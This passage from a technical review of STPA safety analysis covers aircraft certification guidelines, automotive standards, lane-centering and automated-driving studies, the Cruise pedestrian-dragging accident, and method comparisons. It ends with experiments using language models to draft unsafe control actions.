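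*Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems* (Leveson, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) reports that STPA produced safety requirements for the ITP beyond those in DO-312. This is good evidence that the official analysis had gaps, because anyone can read the list of combinations and see that crews might climb without permission. It is weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because the team that developed STPA carried out the comparison with DO-312 already available, and a more careful team using DO-312's own method might have caught some of the same cases. Controlled experiments can better separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it.

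### What certification asks for

Makers of civil aircraft mostly follow two SAE guidelines. ARP4754, now in revision B, covers how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers how to assess their safety. SAE International first published ARP4761 as *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (1996) and issued revision A in December 2023. EUROCAE, the European standards body, published the same guidance that month as *Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023). The guidelines usually apply to new designs or changes to existing ones, and they don't cover security threats.

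Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, ask what would happen if each one failed or misbehaved, and rate the severity. In a preliminary safety assessment, they examine a proposed design and work out what each part must achieve for the whole to be safe enough. SAE International's *Constructing a Development Assurance Plan for Integrated Systems* (2026) describes these assessments as a way to identify, among other things, areas that could lead to cascading failures or unintended behaviour.

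For hardware, the results include limits on the probability of failure. For software, where such limits mean little, engineers assign a development assurance level, which requires more rigorous development and testing when the potential consequences are worse. But rigorous work from a bad specification produces a program that reliably does the wrong thing, as the Mars Polar Lander's software could have done. ARP4754 addresses this by having developers validate their requirements, which means checking that they are correct and complete. STPA fits most naturally into this step because it gives developers a systematic way to look for missing requirements.

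### The same brakes, analysed twice

The best-known comparison of the two approaches is the one on ARP 4761's wheel brakes. The two analyses deal with unwanted braking during takeoff as follows:

| | ARP 4761 | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Unintended braking of all wheels after V1 must occur in fewer than five flights in a billion | Autobrake must not command braking during a normal takeoff |
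| Applies to | The whole brake system, whatever the cause | One controller and one command |
| Engineers can check it by | Combining the failure rates of components | Testing the software, or inspecting records of its commands |
| Leaves open | What the software should do | How often a valve may apply the brakes by itself |

In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes the probability in the first column as typical of the traditional approach. An aircraft needs both kinds of requirement because each specifies something the other leaves out.

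The MIT group released a longer report of the comparison in 2014, before the paper by Fleming and colleagues appeared. A message on a system safety mailing list, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes the report's conclusion that STPA identified hazards the other process omitted, "particularly those associated with software, human factors and operations". Matthew Squair, another engineer on the list, pointed out that the report compared a guideline's worked example with a rerun of that example. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it.

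Ladkin's caution seems right. An example in a guideline illustrates the steps and does not need to find every danger. A team certifying a real aircraft would also draw on pilots, human factors specialists and years of service records. The comparison also concerns the 1996 edition, so it does not establish what engineers would miss under revision A. Its firmest result, about the form of the requirements, depends less on how thorough either team was.

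### Guidance and regulators

SAE has been drafting AIR6913, an information report on using STPA with ARP4761 and ARP4754, for companies that already follow either guideline. An excerpt in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) calls STPA a "supplemental lens" and suggests that companies use it and the existing guidelines to support each other.

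The draft went to SAE's S-18 committee, which also writes ARP4761 and ARP4754. Of the committee's 114 voting members, 48 voted for approval and 32 against. The draft failed because approval needed 75% of the votes cast, or 60. Thomas reports that every member who voted against it proposed wording they would accept, and that the committee would meet monthly to settle the comments before a second ballot. SAE does not appear to have published the report since. In the same month, March 2025, SAE published a general standard for carrying out STPA, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), but a company cannot infer from it what an aviation authority will accept.

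Staff at the regulators have been more enthusiastic than the committee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a project in which its specialists learned STPA alongside others from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brazil's aviation authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how the participants applied STPA to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The participants did not know what problems had appeared in service until they had finished their analysis, when they compared those problems with their findings. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed.

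That exercise is more informative than the survey that followed it, in which more than two-thirds of those who answered each question favoured STPA. Most thought, for example, that it would catch the automation and human factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. But everyone already knew about those problems, and some participants had missed part of the discussion of them. The slides *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025) list several of the questions. These ask whether STPA provides "a stronger way" to do something, which invites a yes, although early participants had written them before they reviewed the method. Thomas also helped to develop STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

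The FAA states in the report that it does not constitute policy, and nobody asked the FAA or EASA for formal positions. The FAA reissued the report in May 2025 only to add an administrative code. Thomas and Van Houdt write that the FAA had no guidance for companies preparing STPA-based submissions, and no criteria specific enough for its own staff to judge them. Both agencies had nevertheless used the method internally. The FAA had included it in certification training for six years, and EASA had applied it to aviation projects and rule-making.

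STPA is therefore a supplement in civil aviation. The standard guidelines do not require it, and the draft that would connect it to them presents it as an addition to the existing assessments. Companies may propose other ways to show that they comply with the regulations, so a manufacturer could submit an STPA, but it could not count on the FAA accepting one in place of the usual analysis. One participant in the FAA project thought STPA might complement the standard process on large airliners and be better suited to smaller, lower-risk aircraft.

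A manufacturer that voluntarily uses STPA and reports a new danger it finds may face a longer certification and questions that a competitor using only the standard methods would avoid. Several participants said that companies therefore have little reason to share what they find. Some wanted pilot programmes in which a manufacturer would use STPA openly and discuss the results with the authorities, and one wanted regulators to "start mandating STPA outcomes".

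## How is the method used for road vehicles?

Two international standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a steering computer losing power. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards from systems that work as their designers intended but are still unsafe.

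Carmakers could not rely on studying malfunctions alone once software began to interpret the road. Simon Friedmann and Julian Ott, engineers at the automotive software company Elektrobit, give an example in Electronic Design. Version 2.5 of Tesla's Autopilot steered a car between two lane markings. If it could detect only one, it followed that marking, which could lead the car into a closed area with a barrier ahead. Every component worked as designed, so an engineer starting from a list of component failures would have had little reason to look for this danger.

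Friedmann and Ott trace the danger to a control algorithm that follows a single marking, combined with a process model that wrongly shows the car in a valid lane. They suggest the unsafe control action (UCA) "Control unit provides inadequate steering", which doesn't specify when the steering is inadequate. A more useful version would be "Autopilot follows a single lane marking when that marking leads out of the lane". Inverting this version gives a rule that Autopilot can satisfy only with feedback about where the marking leads, perhaps from a map.

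### One unsafe action under several standards

Suppose a car drifts out of its lane and the lane-centering system does not steer it back. The UCA is the same whatever the cause, but different standards apply to different causes:

| Cause | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The control module loses power | ISO 26262 |
| The camera cannot make out worn lane markings | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker sends the module false data | Cybersecurity standards |

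The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in June 2022, replacing a 2019 specification. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate misuse and faults that ISO 26262 covers (ISO, 2022). Teams working from different standards might each assume that another team is handling the same danger. STPA makes this less likely because analysts identify unsafe control actions before they ask what could cause them, so all the teams can work from one list.

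Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 requires STPA. ISO 26262 does not recommend any particular method of hazard analysis, according to *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018). ISO 21448 does propose STPA as part of the search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2024). However, ISO 21448's guidance on system analyses is in an annex that ISO labels "informative", so companies do not have to follow it.

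STPA also needs some adaptation because, as *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* points out, it was not developed specifically for ISO 21448. Analysts have to match its terms to the standard's and extend the method. In the Tesla example, ISO 21448 would call the missing lane marking a triggering condition and the rule to follow the remaining marking a functional insufficiency. An STPA analyst would put both in one loss scenario. Friedmann and Ott believe that SOTIF analyses normally leave out a system's false beliefs about the road. That may be true at some companies, but the standard seems to have no reason to exclude them, since finding functional insufficiencies is one of its main aims.

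### SAE's guidance on doing an STPA

Much of the general guidance on STPA began in the car industry. Mark Vernacchia, formerly of General Motors, chairs the SAE task force that wrote this guidance, which has members from companies such as Ford, Volkswagen, Waymo and Boeing. In *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307*, Vernacchia (2025) recalls that the task force set out to write a standard in 2018. But it published its work as a "recommended practice", SAE J3187, because the members had not understood the difference between SAE's two types of document.

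The first edition of J3187, from February 2022, covered only automotive systems. The current edition, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), applies to any industry. In September 2023, SAE International added appendices on using STPA for SOTIF, on human-machine interaction, and on model-based systems engineering, in which engineers design a system around shared digital models. As of September 2025, the task force was working on appendices about security and medical devices.

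SAE published J3307, its general STPA standard, in March 2025. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that J3307 sets out what an STPA requires, while J3187 describes how to do one. For each part of the four steps, J3307 gives the objectives, the activities and the documents that analysts must produce. The task force used SAE's existing standard for failure modes and effects analysis as a template, which helped when one committee member argued that J3307 should be only a recommended practice.

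SAE International presents J3307 as a way to demonstrate that a team has carried out an effective STPA. An auditor can use it to check that the documents exist and that the links between them are complete. But a team could produce every document and still overlook a dangerous context, such as a misleading lane marking in the Autopilot example.

### Lane centering: 48 unsafe control actions

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, applied STPA for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to a generic lane-centering system, which continuously steers a car along a path within its lane. Becker and colleagues wanted to show how engineers could follow the early phase of ISO 26262 using several methods together.

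They considered one loss, a crash. STPA gave six hazards and a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which applies guide words such as "more than intended" to each function, gave five. The extra one was that neither the driver nor the car was steering. The analysts decided that this was a case of badly coordinated handover, which was already on the list, and kept five:

- H1: The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane.
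- H2: The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane.
- H3: The system disengages unexpectedly.
- H4: The driver and the system hand over control improperly.
- H5: The system interferes with other vehicle systems.

The analysts then examined six commands and found 48 UCAs, 21 of which belong to the driver:

| Controller | Command | UCAs |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-centering module | Adjust the car's sideways position | 11 |
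| | Engage | 6 |
| | Disengage or suspend | 10 |
| Driver | Switch the system on | 9 |
| | Switch the system off | 9 |
| | Resume steering | 3 |

The context for the steering adjustment had two variables. One was whether the adjustment would move the car towards its intended path or away from it. The other was whether another system was asking for movement in the same direction, the opposite direction, both or neither. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 contexts. For each context, the analysts considered nine possibilities, including withholding the command, giving it too late and steering too hard. An algorithm that simplifies logical conditions reduced the resulting 72 combinations to 11 statements.

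The HAZOP listed 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. These counts do not show that it was more thorough than STPA, because each HAZOP entry is a malfunction of one function, while each STPA entry is a merged statement about one command.

### When two features want the steering wheel

Some of the cells reveal a conflict. The rows below all concern an adjustment that would bring the car back towards its intended path:

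| Another system requests | Withholding the adjustment | Giving the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H1 | No hazard if correctly timed and sized |
| Movement in the same direction | H1, H5 | No hazard if correctly timed and sized |
| Movement in the opposite direction | H1 | H5 |
| Movement in both directions | H1, H5 | H5 |

In the last two rows, both choices are hazardous. Thomas's formal criteria detect this kind of conflict, and no rule for the lane-centering module alone can resolve it. If the driver has started an automatic lane change, the sensible solution is for lane centering to suspend itself. But that requires the engineers responsible for lane changes to make the same decision about which system has priority. Suspending lane centering also does not resolve the conflict in the last row, where other requests contradict each other even with lane centering switched off.

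Suo applied STPA to this problem because carmakers often add new features to old designs. Suo's tool checked for conflicts between a vehicle's features and identified which decisions the separate design teams had to make together. This is especially useful to a carmaker because each team's requirements may be consistent on their own, and the problem may appear only when both teams' features are in the same car.

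### Handing back to a driver who is not watching

Another UCA from the Volpe study is that the lane-centering system disengages when the driver is not engaged in driving. Yet Becker and colleagues assume that systems that rely on an attentive driver will do this, as products then on the market did. The owner's manual for one system indicated that the system might warn an inattentive driver and disengage within five seconds. According to one study they cite, a driver can respond to a warning by steering in about 0.7 seconds, but others suggest that a distracted driver needs around 10 seconds to refocus on the road.

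A fallback is itself a control action, so an analyst has to ask when it would be unsafe, just as with any other command. Disengaging can leave nobody steering, as the UCA shows, even though it is meant to stop the system from driving without supervision. Staying engaged is dangerous too, so engineers may need a third option, such as slowing to a stop while still steering.

After finding the hazards, Becker and colleagues rated them using ISO 26262. An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous safety measures, and depends on three judgements:

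- **Severity:** how badly a crash could injure people.
- **Exposure:** how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
- **Controllability:** how easily the people involved could avoid the harm.

Leaving the lane because of too little steering is rated B if the system keeps the driver attentive, but D if the driver may be distracted. The crash would be just as severe and the road just as common, but a distracted driver would be less able to prevent the crash. Rating exposure does not require estimating how often the software will make a mistake, so the method partly avoids Leveson's objection that nobody can predict such errors. Somebody must still judge what a driver will manage to do in an emergency.

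The study covers only part of the problem that led carmakers to STPA. Becker and colleagues followed ISO 26262 in restricting it to malfunctioning electronics, and they excluded perception failures and poor lighting. The study would therefore not have covered Autopilot following a misleading lane marking. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that such hazards need a separate analysis.

### Splitting up an automated driver

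In a car that drives itself, analysts have to divide many of the driver's decisions among software controllers. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, propose a control structure for a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways but needs a person ready to take over. The work is a collaboration between the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex. It uses three levels of decision from SAE's standard definitions of driving automation:

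| Controller | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Strategic | The goal of the trip, including whether to start or abandon it |
| Tactical | Which manoeuvre to make and what path the car should follow |
| Operational | How to steer, accelerate and brake to stay on that path |

The division of responsibilities between controllers determines which one is the source of a UCA. Yang and colleagues make the operational controller responsible only for following the path, not for judging whether the path is safe. If the car accurately follows a path into a stationary lorry, the unsafe action belongs to the tactical controller. This division keeps each set of rules short, but the tactical controller needs any feedback from the wheels and brakes that could show its path is unsafe.

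Yang and colleagues also require the strategic controller to reject any goal it cannot guarantee to reach safely. Taken literally, this would rule out every trip on a public road, because no controller can guarantee that one will be safe. They make the requirement more practical by having the controller keep reviewing its decision. If conditions change, it can either ask the user to take over or change the goal to a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping somewhere safe. The guarantee then depends on this fallback being safe whenever the car needs it.

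To find UCAs, the analyst considers what each controller might do in known driving situations. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Yang and colleagues consider driving situations such as cruising, avoiding an object and responding to an unplanned event. For each, they ask whether steering or speed control could be missing, unnecessary, too strong, too weak or badly timed. A known situation in which the analyst finds a UCA belongs in Area 2. If the analyst finds a hazardous situation that nobody had considered, it moves from Area 3 to Area 2.

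The published UCAs make little use of the three-level structure. All ten examples name the whole automated driving system as the source, so an engineer could not tell which controller the resulting rule applies to. Several contexts are also too vague to program. For example, in one UCA the system provides "unnecessary" control while maintaining its path, with no criterion for when control is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues report 13 hazards and 24 control flows for only the strategic and operational controllers, although they consider the tactical controller the most critical for safety.

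They argue that analysts should derive scenarios from the interaction between the car and its environment rather than from a fixed list. They say this makes completeness "no longer theoretically impossible". This is plausible for a finite model of the environment, but analysts can still miss a scenario if the model omits a relevant condition, such as a person lying underneath the car.

### The Cruise accident

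That condition arose in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. The car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, when the pedestrian had only just landed in its lane. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

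| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at about 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.8 | The car comes to a stop |
| 3.8 | The car is moving again, and its traction control reacts to the pedestrian's resistance |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car reaches its final position |

Moving out of traffic is normally a safe response to a collision, because another vehicle might hit a car that stays in its lane. Cruise's software could make either an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over. It selected the outermost lane stop because it had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the position as a suitable place to stop.

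Exponent looked for root causes and contributing factors, not UCAs, so the following STPA is an illustration and not one of its findings. The loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. The UCA is:

> The automated driving system commands the car to pull over when a person is beneath it.

The controller constraint is that the system must not command a pullover in that context. The UCA does not mention a side collision because the software had wrongly identified the impact as one. Even a correct identification would not have shown that a pullover was safe, since a car can hit somebody with its side and still end up on top of them. The software needs to represent whether anyone is under the car as well as where the impact occurred.

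The constraint also covers other reasons for pulling over. Cruise's software responded to some of its own malfunctions by pulling over, which would be just as dangerous with a person under the car. A rule only about misclassified collisions would not cover those cases. Other movements, such as driving forward to make room for an ambulance, would need similar constraints.

The car can obey the rule only if it gets feedback before it moves. The traction-control event and the wheel mismatch were strong clues, but both came after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian, so they could have shortened the movement but not prevented it. The left side camera was more useful because it showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A sensor under the car could provide a second source of feedback,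 as could a record that somebody had been close to the bumper and then disappeared from view.

After a collision, it may still be unclear whether anyone is under the car. The cautious rule is to stay still until sensors or a person confirm that the space is clear. Cruise had remote staff who monitored its cars, but this one moved again within about two seconds of stopping, which left them almost no time to check. The cautious rule would also leave some cars blocking traffic after trivial bumps. Staying still is dangerous too if someone is under the car in a live traffic lane, so the design needs other protection, such as hazard lights and an immediate call to the emergency services.

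This is weaker evidence for STPA than it may appear, because the UCA is easy to write once the accident has happened. An analyst working beforehand would have had to think of a person beneath the car as a possible context. STPA does prompt the right question, which is when pulling over would be unsafe, but "somebody is already under the car" is a less obvious answer than "somebody is in the way". Starting from malfunctions would probably have helped less, since the car's software had registered no degraded state just before the accident.

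An analyst could extend the control structure to include regulators, who need accurate feedback about accidents to decide whether driverless cars may operate. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. According to the investigation that Cruise released, staff planned to rely on a full video to show what happened, but poor internet connections probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. Nobody at those meetings described the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld this information.

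## How complete and repeatable are the lists that analysts produce?

An analyst at Cruise could have followed every step of STPA and still overlooked the context of a person beneath the car. Engineers who rely on a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) therefore need to know how much it might leave out and whether a second analyst would have written the same list.

### What "provably complete" can mean

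Leveson and Thomas call the four types of UCA "provably complete", and a short argument supports this claim. In any context, a controller either gives a command or withholds it. If giving the command can lead to a hazard, then either no form of it is safe in that context, or its size, direction, timing or duration is wrong. The four types cover all these cases, because Leveson and Thomas count wrong size and direction as ways of giving a command unsafely.

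The argument guarantees that every unsafe command or omission fits somewhere in the table, but an analyst still has to think of it. The types help mainly by prompting analysts to ask questions. Analysts could always have recorded an action that lasts too long as a failure to give a "stop" command, but they missed some of these UCAs until Thomas added a category for them.

No similar proof exists for contexts because, as Thomas accepts, the analyst has to find the relevant variables. A reviewer looking for empty cells in a table would not notice an omitted variable. The train-door table, for example, omits which side of the train the platform is on, so its row for an ordinary stop at a platform classifies opening the doors as safe, even for doors on the side away from the platform.

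Analysts cannot derive losses and hazards by logic alone, because these depend on what stakeholders value. A bad action that leads to none of the listed hazards can show that one is missing, as the needless software rollback did, but only if somebody recognises the action as bad without relying on the list. An analyst who only checked whether each action led to a listed hazard would have marked the rollback as safe.

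### Who compared STPA with older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario that those methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure. They say that in some cases, only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. They also say that STPA takes far less time and far fewer resources. In a footnote, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

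Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In one they describe, Ishimatsu, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues used STPA on the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed spacecraft that carries cargo to the International Space Station, and concluded that the method identified all the causes in the fault trees used to certify the spacecraft, along with others in its software and design. In another, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for the In-Trail Procedure that were in neither of the official analyses. The wheel-brake comparison also came from the MIT group.

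The developers of a method probably apply it better than most people, so these studies are a reasonable test of what STPA can find when experts use it, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary team will find. A team that already has the older analysis can also use it to check its own list. The FAA's blind exercise avoided this problem.

### A controlled experiment

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They built software for STPA but did not invent it. Their 21 participants were students with some background in embedded software but little experience of safety analysis.

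Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. For each method, the group had two hours of training and then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software. The students compared their individual results and agreed on a common list.

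| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements produced | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the requirement categories covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the proportion of correct answers found. They had no list of correct answers and instead divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement for a system or, more plausibly, they counted shared requirements more than once in the total. The figures show that STPA produced the most requirements, but not whether it found everything the other methods found.

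The second row is a better measure of breadth, and FMEA came close to STPA on it. The categories included missing inputs, wrong outputs and missing feedback. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took them partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA.

The differences in effectiveness and time between STPA and each of the other methods were statistically significant, but every average in the table comes from only three group lists. STPA took 22 minutes longer than FMEA, contrary to the claim that it is much cheaper, but two hours of work by beginners is a poor guide to the cost of an industrial project. The STPA groups also used nearly all the available time, so they might have found more if they had had longer.

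### Eight hazards that STPA missed

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA. Beer, who had not seen the results, then applied FMEA using the same documents. The two analyses took about the same time, although nobody measured it precisely.

STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Sulaman matched the two lists, Beer reviewed the matches, and together they counted 30 distinct hazards:

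| Found with | Distinct hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

The text of the study instead gives 13 shared hazards and nine found only with STPA. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared entries in the FMEA list correspond to only 11 in the STPA list. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found.

This result contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything older methods find. One of the eight hazards the STPA analysis missed is the car failing to switch from automatic to manual braking, which Beer gave a risk priority number of 80, the highest in the FMEA. STPA can easily describe this failure, for example as a braking command from the driver that has no effect, but Sulaman's analysis did not include it.

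FMEA also did better on software than its critics might expect. Sulaman and colleagues classified five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found as software errors, compared with eight of the 11 that only STPA found. STPA did better on interactions between components, which accounted for two of its unique hazards and none of FMEA's, and it gave more detailed causes. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods complemented each other.

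A supporter of STPA could argue that Sulaman's STPA was not very good. Sulaman rated a missing collision warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would prevent a crash if everything else worked. Leveson and Thomas reject that reasoning in the later *Handbook*, where a safeguard does not excuse a UCA. Sulaman's list of commands also includes signals from sensors, which the *Handbook* would treat as feedback. But Sulaman had about five years of research experience with safety analysis, and many engineers who try STPA will have less. Because only one analyst used each method, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill.

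The overlap between the lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many hazards both analysts missed, although Sulaman and colleagues do not do this. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. FMEA found 19 distinct hazards, and STPA found 11 of those, or 58%. If the 22 hazards that STPA found were also 58% of all the hazards, the total would be 22 ÷ 0.58, or about 38. The two lists contain 30 between them, so about eight would still be missing.

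That calculation assumes that finding a hazard with one method does not change the chance of finding it with the other. More than eight remain if both analysts noticed the obvious hazards and missed the obscure ones, and fewer than eight if the methods tend to find different kinds of hazard.

The conclusions of other comparisons are mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites two studies that concluded STPA was the best at covering the most important hazards of autonomous ships. It also cites Bensaci and colleagues, who judged STPA superior to bowtie analysis for mobile robots but recommended using both. A bowtie diagram puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Sun and colleagues applied STPA and three other methods to automatic car brakes and found that each method had advantages and disadvantages.

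### Would another analyst write the same list?

An analyst who repeats an STPA may not reproduce the original list. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) examined STPA and two other whole-system methods. It measured whether analysts agreed with their own earlier results and how well their results matched a reference standard. The measures came from signal detection theory and were based on counts of the risks that an analyst correctly identified (hits), overlooked (misses) or listed when they were not in the reference (false alarms).

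STPA identified the most risks of the three methods, but the reliability and validity of all three were only weak to moderate. Reliability here means how consistent one person's results were over time. Results from different people are probably no more consistent, because people also differ in knowledge and experience.

Combining several people's lists may help. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, studied Net-HARMS, one of the other two methods in the 2022 comparison. Individual participants performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts who reviewed the false alarms thought some might be real risks. An analyst's apparent mistake may therefore be a gap in the reference list, which makes any validity score uncertain.

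Dallat and Salmon did not test STPA, but the reason pooling works applies to it too. If each analyst independently has a probability p of finding a particular UCA, the probability that at least one of k analysts finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.5, four analysts would find it about 94% of the time. However, if none of them knows about the variable a UCA depends on, p is zero, and adding more analysts like them does not help. A team therefore benefits from varied expertise, as Leveson and Thomas recommend. It may also help if members write separate lists before they meet, so that the first person to speak does not narrow everyone else's search.

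### Language models that write UCAs

Filling in UCA tables is slow and repetitive, so several research teams have tried using large language models for it. Early results were poor. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that judged fewer than half of a model's outputs correct and another that judged about half correct.

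Raeisdanaei and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving the model more information. They took the wheel-brake example from the *Handbook* and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its losses and hazards, a picture of the control structure and some sample answers. They asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios, which people familiar with STPA then judged:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
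|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The score for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt included hazards from other examples in the *Handbook*, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards instead of the wheel brakes. One was a communication error that prevented a satellite from collecting scientific data. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, but these scenarios would not help somebody designing brakes. Without them, 27 useful scenarios remain.

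Some of the UCAs also need rewriting. In one, the brake computer "does not engage Autobrake mode when required". The words "when required" do not specify a context, so inverting the UCA would not give a programmer a usable rule. The model also linked this UCA to aircraft coming too close together in flight, which wheel brakes cannot cause.

The 78% score for UCAs measures what share of the model's answers were good, but not how many UCAs it missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have encountered the *Handbook* during training, which would make the task easier than analysing a new system. GPT-4o is also old, so its error rate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

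Engineers still define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, review the model's answers and add whatever is missing. Based on these figures, they would discard 11 of every 50 UCAs but would have to read all 50 to find them. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not measure how much time the model saved.

Models may also help check lists that people have written. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which losses and hazards should be linked in five of the *Handbook*'s examples, a total of 75 possible pairs. It found every link that Leveson and Thomas had made and suggested some others. Raeisdanaei and colleagues reasonably conclude that the *Handbook*'s radiation therapy example should have linked unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to the loss that covers physical injury to non-patients.

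### A tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a program designed to stop a language model from skipping any type of UCA. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The program then creates four slots for every command in that structure, one for each type of UCA. The model must fill each slot with a UCA or explain why that type does not apply. Tetteh and colleagues call this "completeness by construction".

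It guarantees only that the model considers all four types for the commands it has already listed. The model still chooses those commands, as well as the contexts, losses and hazards. The effect of that choice is clear from an experiment in which four models analysed the same description of the program itself. Tetteh and colleagues report the number of slots as the number of UCAs, so dividing by four gives the number of commands that each model listed:

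| Model | Slots | Commands | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 241 |

Claude Sonnet 4 listed about five times as many commands as GPT-4o. Some of the difference may come from dividing the same commands more finely, so the longest list is not necessarily the most complete. But an engineer who used only GPT-4o would not know that another model could list 50 more commands to consider. The models also differed on three more conventional systems: an emergency brake for cars, a medical infusion pump and a landing controller for drones. Five models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 UCAs per system.

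The program can also provide too few slots. Three of the six UCAs for Autobrake's Brake command involve giving the command, but the program has only one slot for that type. A model that put one UCA in each slot would leave out at least two of the six.

The model DeepSeek-V3 gave incomplete answers for eight slots, which the program recorded as "not applicable" while logging the fault. "Not analysed" would be a safer label, because a reader who saw only the table might conclude that the model had considered those cases and found no danger.

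To find weaknesses like these, Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the program itself. One danger was that it might email a report containing errors, so they made it block PDFs and emails until its automatic checks pass or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. The analysis led to 21 principles for writing an STPA and eight for running the program. The writing principles raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard.

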